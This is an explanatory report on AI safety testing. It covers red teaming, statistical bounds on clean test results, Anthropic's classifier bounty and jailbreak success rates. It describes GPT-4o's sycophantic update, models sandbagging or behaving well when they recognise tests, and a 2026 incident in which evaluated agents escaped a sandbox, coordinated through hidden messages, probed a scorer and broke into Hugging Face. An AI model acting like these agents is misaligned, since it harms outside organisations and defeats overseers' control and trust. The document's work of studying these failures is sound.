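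Even a success rate of 3.3 percent matters, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Zou and colleagues collected the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules they were tested on within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A second team would therefore very probably also have concluded that these agents could not be relied on to obey their rules under attack, though it might not have found the same attacks.

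In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI says that it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Some systems took much longer to defeat than others. For two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

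That is an increase of about 40 times, so whether a team finds the weakness depends partly on how much time it has. A competent team with one afternoon would have found a way past the earlier model's safeguards but could easily have reported that the later model was secure.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A company that does pay for two teams can use their results to estimate how many flaws neither has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

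Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in the health chatbot and team B, working separately, finds 30. They have 12 in common. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40 flaws, or 30 percent. If team A's flaws are typical, team B has also found about 30 percent of all the flaws there are. Since team B found 30, the total must be about 100:

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

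The two teams together know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws. The estimate therefore suggests that about 42 remain.

The estimate is weak because it assumes that the flaws team A finds are typical. Some flaws are so easy to find that almost every team finds them, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. Suppose the chatbot really has 200 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 180 are hard. Team A finds 16 of the easy ones (80 percent) and 24 of the hard ones, while team B finds 12 of the easy ones (60 percent) and 18 of the hard ones.

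With these figures, the teams again find 40 and 30 flaws. If their finds are independent within each group, the teams should share about 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6 easy flaws and 180 × (24/180) × (18/180) = 2.4 hard ones. The overlap is again 12 and the estimate is again 100, but the true total is 200. The company would think 42 flaws remained when the real number was 142, nearly all of them hard to find.

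Flaws that neither team could have found don't affect the estimate. If both teams worked in one-hour sessions, the chatbot could have any number of problems that appear only on the fourth evening, and the calculation would still give 100. It is therefore safer to read the result as a rough minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company tells team A to concentrate on medicines and team B on privacy, they will have few findings in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. Careless matching can also raise the estimate. One team might write "ignores the user's weight" and the other "gives adult doses to children" about the same flaw. If the company recognises only eight of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 40 × 30 ÷ 8 = 150. Somebody who understands both reports has to decide which findings are the same.

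The calculation also works for hazard analyses, although matching is harder because analysts can describe the same scenario at different levels of detail. The two hospital groups could have used it on their lists of failures and, because the lists overlapped so little, would have concluded that many failures were probably missing from both.

### What each method is good for

No study has measured how reliable the two methods are across all the kinds of harm an AI developer worries about, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far. They cover five possible problems in the health chatbot.

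| Problem | Hazard analysis | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives a warning when the counsellor queue is full | Good, because the diagram has no arrow for the warning | Poor, unless testers fill the queue and check who is told |
| The chatbot states a forbidden dose when a user rewords the question | Poor at predicting which wording works | Good, if moderate effort is enough |
| The chatbot has no safeguard for questions about children's doses | Good, if analysts have listed parents as users | Good, because one question can reveal it |
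| The chatbot gradually discourages a lonely user from seeing friends | Fair at naming the danger, poor at judging whether it happens | Poor in short sessions |
| A patient's record leaks only after an unusual series of steps across several programs | Poor, unless the diagram includes those programs | Depends heavily on the testers' skill, time and access |

Red teams do best when a failure is quick to produce and easy to recognise. These failures include missing safeguards, familiar kinds of harm and safeguards that a skilled person can defeat in a few hours. Red teams do worse when the harm takes weeks to develop, depends on what happens after the conversation, or comes from an answer that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous. They also easily miss very rare failures.

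Hazard analysts can find a failure without seeing it happen, so they are better than red teamers at noticing that a warning reaches no one or that two teams of programmers have made different assumptions. Their main weakness with AI models is that they can't predict a model's behaviour from a diagram. An analyst of GPT-4o could have written "the model speaks in a voice it should not use", but no diagram would have suggested that the voice would be the user's own.

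The road-closure program shows the opposite case. A tester might have noticed that the map showed 25th Street as open when it should have been closed. If she had put this down to a single failed request and entered the closure by hand, she would have corrected the map but left the flaw in the program. The analysts showed why the error would happen again by explaining how the program compared its lists.

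The methods are therefore most useful when each team works independently before seeing the other's findings. If the health company gives its red team the full hazard list at the start, the testers will probably check the list and explore less. Their results will then overlap with the analysts' because they worked from the same list, and the company won't be able to use the overlap to estimate what both have missed. It could instead give the testers a week without the list, record what they find, and then hand over the scenarios that need testing, such as the overdose message that arrives when every counsellor is busy.

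## What does it show when a red team finds nothing?

A company can use the overlap between two red teams' findings to estimate what both have missed, but only if the teams found something. If neither team could get the health chatbot to state a dangerous dose, the formula gives 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The company then has to decide without an estimate how much to trust the two clean reports.

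If a tester gets the chatbot to give a dangerous dose even once, and a colleague can reproduce it, they have proved that the weakness exists, however many other attempts found nothing. No number of attempts that find nothing can prove that there is no weakness. They can only show that the failure is probably rarer than some limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a share p of its conversations, and each test is an independent, random draw from the conversations it will have with users. The probability that one test comes out clean is 1 − p, and the probability that all n tests do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a completely clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

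(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If a red team finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above that bound, the testers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

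After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to three a day, the company would need 10 million clean tests, equal to a full day of conversations.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a complication can claim only that the complication rate is below about 3 percent.

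The figure of 3,000 dangerous answers is an upper bound, not a prediction. Drug-safety staff also use the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can cause problems when people use them in further calculations. If the health company multiplied 3,000 by the share of users who would take the dose, and then by the cost of treating each of them, a manager could easily mistake the resulting worst case for a prediction.

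The real upper bound may also be higher than 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers who are told a treatment caused no harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to the chatbot. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If every test lasted one message, the result doesn't cover harm that develops over four evenings.

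Testers also rarely have as many independent trials as tests, because they often write a few hundred templates and vary the wording. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ measures how closely the results from one template agree. With 25 variations and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 tests count as about 2,900 independent ones. The ceiling for the chatbot then rises from 3,000 dangerous answers a day to about 10,000. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it is certain that the ceiling rises.

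Published results often leave out what readers need for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The model gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Users need that count to know how often the model answered these prompts harmfully.

### Why the bound fails against attackers

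The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of future conversations. That can be roughly true for parents asking about doses, if the company's tests copy the way real parents write, but it isn't true for a thief who wants health records.

Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot reveal another patient's record. A red team that tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 99 percent chance of missing it. A thief can search more efficiently, because he learns from each refusal and borrows tricks that worked on other chatbots. Once he finds the right phrasing, he can use it on every record, or publish it for thousands of people to use the same evening. The red team would have been right that the phrasing is extremely rare, but the patients' records would still have been exposed.

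A clean result against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* describes models trained to withstand one of three known attack methods at a time. Attacks of the other kinds still succeeded at double-digit percentage rates. A team that tested such a model only with the method it was trained to withstand could have reported that the model was secure.

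### The rate below which tests cannot certify safety

The rule of three gives a ceiling for any number of clean tests. Kaur asks how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. The paper compares two possibilities, that the harm rate is some worrying value p, or that it is a fraction r of that value. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

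likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The 10,000 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of 0.0067 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 against half that rate, so the odds of the worse rate fall about 150-fold. For 1 in 100,000 against half that, the ratio is 0.95, so a manager who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the worse one at just under 49 percent.

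The formula can also show how many tests a company needs. If τ is the ratio it wants to reach, it needs about −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)] clean tests. A company that can afford at most N tests therefore can't get the evidence it wants for any rate below

smallest certifiable rate ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 tests and the modest aim of halving the odds of p relative to half of p, this gives p = 0.693 ÷ 50,000, or about 1 in 72,000. The table shows how many clean, independent tests Kaur calculates for other aims, again comparing each rate with half of it.

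| Aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How sure a regulator should be that a model is safe depends on what is at stake. Kaur shows that a regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should approve a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about one in 100. Testing can easily meet this standard for a harm that occurs once in 100 conversations. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000, it would take almost a million tests, and Kaur argues that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

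To use the table, the company has to decide which harm rate worries it, but nobody knows the true rate for the worst harms. For help with biological weapons, for instance, Kaur claims only that current evidence doesn't rule out a rate below the boundary.

The paper also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 tests and a choice between harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, it is 1.4 times as strong. But the testers should expect about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, not bad news that the clean result outweighs. A single failure suggests the higher rate and still counts for less than a clean result only between rates of about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. Even then, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the harm, which is separate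 from how often the harm happens.

### Counting a whole campaign as one trial

Kaur extends the formula to red teams that adapt their attacks. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n campaigns that all fail, the ratio is

[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to one ninth of their previous value (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Skilled attackers can therefore avoid the need for such a large benchmark, provided they succeed much more often against unsafe systems than acceptable ones.

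But suppose the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable systems. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by only 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds, and five failed campaigns together provide slightly less evidence than the single one above. Both campaigns succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems, so an attack success rate alone isn't enough to tell how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

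Here, n is the number of whole campaigns, not messages. A pharmacist who sends the chatbot 100 messages, each responding to the last reply, has completed one trial. For a second trial, somebody else has to start again without seeing her notes. A company that counted her messages as 100 trials would greatly overstate its evidence.

The company can measure q₁ by running the campaign on a system it knows is weak, which is another reason to follow CSET's advice and test a version without safeguards. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur invented the rates in these examples and writes that almost no developers report their own. Until they do, the extension is mainly useful for showing a company what it has to measure.

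### Eight test sets against the boundary

Kaur also calculates how likely an unsafe model is to get a clean result on each of eight public sets of 250 to 2,100 test questions. For a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100, the chance is less than 5 percent on seven of the eight sets. For a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59 percent on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

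Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers. If one model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and another does so half as often, a comparison using the largest set would detect the difference only 59 percent of the time, and one using AdvBench would detect it 23 percent of the time. A comparison would need about 3,700 questions per model to reach the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting it.

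These figures depend on assumed harm rates and on the size of each set, so they don't rank the sets by quality. The eight sets also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

Larger test sets would not solve every problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the test questions resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Finding no failures with these questions therefore shows little about ordinary use. The questions may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

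### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that produces no failures. Testers usually record only whether an answer was harmful. But because a model's answers vary, a question that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability, which testers can estimate by asking the question many times. They can also calculate the chance that the model will produce one specific sentence directly from the probabilities it assigns to each successive word.

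Much of the danger comes from the few questions most likely to produce a dangerous answer. The worst question in a large collection is usually worse than the worst in a small one, and the researchers found that it gets worse in a regular way. Suppose the worst of 100 questions to the health chatbot produces a dangerous dose once in 10,000 tries, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in questions, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then produce a dangerous dose about once in 50 tries. If the testers had asked each of their 1,000 questions once, they would very probably have seen nothing wrong.

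The researchers fit the trend to the ten worst questions in the sample. They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of cases.

Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been huge. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a developer feel safe.

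Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller trial that used complete answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst question would draw a harmful answer more than half the time.

The overall risk can be high even if no single question is very dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

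The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that attackers will not adapt to the model. The researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. For the health chatbot, 10,000 tests would cover one day of 10 million conversations, but a month would be outside that range. The researchers expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but checking would take millions or billions of questions. The forecast could help the company plan for parents and for attackers who copy and paste old tricks, but it would help much less against the thief who learns from each refusal.

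### Two rounds against Anthropic's classifiers

In late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic twice invited outsiders to attack a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the answer as the model produces it, and either can block the conversation. Anthropic trained them on examples a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because somebody making a weapon would need help with many steps.

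*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first round was a bounty programme to which Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions.

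The second round was a public demonstration in February 2025, after Anthropic had changed the system to refuse fewer harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of both rounds, reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
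|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after seeing which answers counted | An automatic grader |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

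This is an imperfect natural experiment because the two systems differed. The first was so strict that it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. In tests of the improved method, the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The questions and the feedback also differed, so the successful attack doesn't prove that the bounty hunters had overlooked a weakness in the first system.

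The rule of three suggests that the bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak was weaker evidence than it looked. If each of the 183 participants counts as one trial, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, or 1.6 percent. At that rate, a group of 339 people would have five or six successes. If everybody in the bounty programme had the same 1 in 339 chance as people in the demonstration, the whole group would still have found nothing 58 percent of the time. This estimate is rough, because participants differ widely in skill and some teamed up, but the two results could have come from equally strong systems.

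The first round also had partial successes. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Another seemed to contain answers to all ten, but Anthropic discovered that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the system's setup, not to the classifiers. That distinction is useful to engineers, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

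Willison (2025), a software blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic paid for partial successes and published them, but anyone who heard only that testers had found no universal jailbreak would not know about them. Under a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as those of an unguarded model, the best participant succeeded on only six questions, counting all of that person's reports. The same round therefore looks better or worse depending on how success is defined.

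Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A criminal would have no grader and would have to test each answer by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. It has since developed a successor to these classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes another round of human red teaming.

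### When success rates cannot be compared

A nearly clean result may not show that a company's chatbot is safer than a competitor's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that attack success rates often don't support such comparisons, because rates with the same name can measure different things.

The number of attempts matters most. Suppose the chatbot states a dangerous dose 1 percent of the time for each of 100 forbidden questions. If the testers ask each question once, they should expect a success rate of about 1 percent. If they ask each question ten times and count it as a success when any answer is dangerous, the expected rate for the same chatbot is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. With 100 attempts per question it is 63 percent, and with 392 it is 98 percent.

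Researchers reported an 89 percent success rate for their own attack on the Llama 2 model and 31 percent for an established one. But they gave their own attack 392 attempts per question and judged the established one on a single answer. Their attack may still be better, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* then tried the simplest possible attack on a smaller version of Llama 2. It asked 160 supposedly forbidden questions without disguise, 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. The model answered 83 percent of the questions at least once. In an earlier study of 17 elaborate attacks on that model, the best scored 88 percent and many scored below 60. The earlier study used a different grader, so the comparison is inexact, but repetition alone seems to explain much of the attacks' success.

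Some of the questions should not have counted as harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Another ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but the researchers thought answering would clearly break them in only one case. Sensible answers to the other nine would raise the success rate without making anybody less safe.

Grader errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose both systems give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first system, the grader catches 90 percent of harmful answers but also flags 30 percent of harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent. On the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, so the reported rate is 46 percent. A buyer would probably choose the second system, although only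 the grader's mistakes differ. Developers could detect this by checking the grader separately on each system, but they rarely do.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately do worse on tests they detect, which would hide a dangerous ability. A model could also refuse a harmful request because it recognises a test, then comply when a real user asks. Tests may not be very hard to recognise, because the questions in public test sets closely resemble each other and are quite unlike ordinary messages.

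Suppose the health chatbot recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean tests then provide evidence about its usual behaviour. The upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day. If the chatbot recognises every test, the clean result sets no upper bound on how often it gives real users dangerous answers.

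If the chatbot behaves well because it recognises tests, more tests of the same kind would not help, since each would trigger the same behaviour. Trying the campaign first on a system with a known weakness could mislead the company. If that system doesn't recognise tests, the campaign will succeed against it and seem better at exposing the chatbot's weaknesses than it is. The company could roughly estimate how many tests the chatbot recognises by mixing them with real conversations and asking it to pick them out. But a chatbot that behaves differently when it detects a test might recognise this one too, and give wrong answers.

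## Why do tests miss harms that lie outside the threat model?

More trials help only if they could reveal the harm. The health company could ask its chatbot ten million questions about doses, get a correct answer to every one, and still not learn that the chatbot encourages lonely users to stay at home.

A company uses its threat model to decide whom testers should imitate, and a team told to act as thieves won't write the way a grieving widower would. The company also decides whether a test begins with an empty conversation or after a month of daily use, what counts as a failure, and which of its systems to examine. A harm can fall outside any of these limits. OpenAI has described two such harms in unusual detail. One arose while people were using ChatGPT normally, and the test itself caused the other.

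### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of giving them good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally reliant on the model.

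The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. In-house experts then talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

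None of the offline evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also questions about suicide and health. OpenAI says it red-teams its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and doesn't say whether a red team examined it.

OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good results from automated evaluations and user trials against a few experts' unease. They released the update because users had responded well, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to put those results ahead of the experts' judgment. That seems right in this case, but the choice was harder than it looks now, because experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off in many releases, and OpenAI doesn't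 report how often such doubts turn out to be justified.

The A/B test results were also less independent of the training than they appeared. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. OpenAI believes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in the tests because of the fault they should have exposed. The health company would make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot to reassure patients and then checked the result by asking them whether they felt reassured.

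OpenAI had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, much as parts that worked individually did on the Mars Polar Lander. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but had no test for the problem behaviour.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

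### Harm that builds up slowly or across many users

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Many attack tests also miss harms that build up over many conversations. A tester opens a new conversation and asks for something forbidden, and a grader checks whether the reply contains it. This works well for stolen records, because one reply is enough to do the harm. But suppose a widower tells the health chatbot every evening that he would rather talk to it than visit his daughter. "There's nothing wrong with a quiet evening" is a reasonable answer once. If he gets the same answer for 40 evenings, he may stop seeing her altogether, but a grader who reads one reply at a time would pass all 40 replies.

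Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own in August 2025, so a test of opening messages could badly underestimate the danger. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.1 percent chance of endorsing a dangerous idea in its first reply, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further reply, reaching 6 percent at the 60th. Testers who tried only opening messages would measure 0.1 percent. If they assumed that this rate stayed constant and that replies were independent, they would expect at least one dangerous reply in 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6 percent, of 60-reply conversations. With the rising rate, the figure is about 85 percent.

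Even a long test can miss harms that depend on a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT can remember things from those conversations, and OpenAI saw cases in which this memory made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. A red teamer with a new account has no such history, and to invent one she would need to know which memories matter.

Some harms are hard to see even in a complete record of one person's conversations. Suppose a chatbot advises 80 percent of people with a certain set of symptoms to see a doctor, but only 70 percent of those who write poor English. No single conversation looks wrong, because not everybody with these symptoms needs a doctor. Somebody would have to compare the advice across thousands of people to notice that one group was getting worse care.

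Small trials can also miss harms that are rare for each user but affect many people in total. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If a flattering model pushed one in 10,000 of them into a serious crisis each week, it would harm 50,000 people a week, but a one-week trial with 5,000 users would probably include no such case. Even if it included one, the company might see only a user who sent many messages and rated the replies highly.

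Longer tests would help, but they are hard to finish before developers change the product. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a little under a year, about one every ten weeks. A three-month study of users would often end after OpenAI had replaced the version being studied.

### The evaluation that became an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems, and during the test the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal had got hold of the models.

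The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software weakness into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it described as "highly isolated".

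The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages and had internet access. The table lists the main events, mostly drawn from two OpenAI sources, its technical report on the incident and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
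| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices this and some of the messages |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run doesn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
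| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it. Willison notes that it did not know which model the agent was using. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

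METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had allowed two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to work on its premises for six days.

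OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would reject any flag not obtained by the intended method. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the agents had nothing to gain from the attack.

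METR's numbers are probably sound as estimates, but its explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Other tests have gone wrong in related ways. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a day before the disclosure that it had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI separately reports that a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside testing partner, let models reach the public internet during exercises that should have been offline. Anthropic, Meta and Google have made similar disclosures.

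### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI's main assumption was that the sandbox would hold. Its staff had "tested and validated" it, but they didn't know about the flaws in the package server. OpenAI had restricted the network to prevent uncontrolled traffic, block forbidden sites and track what each model did online. Because many tasks require an agent to install software, OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

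The company had also intended each run to be separate, but agents in different runs used the same server and, at first, the same login, so one agent could leave a message that hundreds of others would find. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs constant human direction, or that the attackers' attention and ability to coordinate will limit it.

OpenAI had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. It used them for many training runs and for most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not for this evaluation, so nobody was watching the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned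 from this incident.

Switching off the safeguards also mattered. CSET advises including a version without safeguards in tests, but that version is also the most dangerous one to test. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Safeguards designed to protect the public from OpenAI's customers would also have given Hugging Face some protection.

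### A hazard analysis of the test itself

Threat models for cyber evaluations usually cover what someone might do with the model after release. An analyst could also treat the evaluation itself as the system and ask how it might cause a loss. One loss would be damage to an organisation unconnected to the test, and the hazard would be that agents under test can act on outside systems. The list below applies STPA to that hazard. It relies heavily on hindsight, because it includes only the entries that turned out to matter.

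| Unsafe control action | What OpenAI's staff or records could have shown by 7 July |
|---|---|
| The network controls let agents use a server that can reach the internet | Agents had already reached the internet this way in May |
| The test software keeps an agent working when its task may have no solution | None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Security staff let a run continue when agents have left their assigned task | On-call staff had done this on 27 June |
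| Staff who see forbidden behaviour don't tell those who can stop the tests | This had happened in late May |
| Managers restart the tests before anyone has understood why the agents were communicating | The people leading the response to the outage did not know how significant the messages were |

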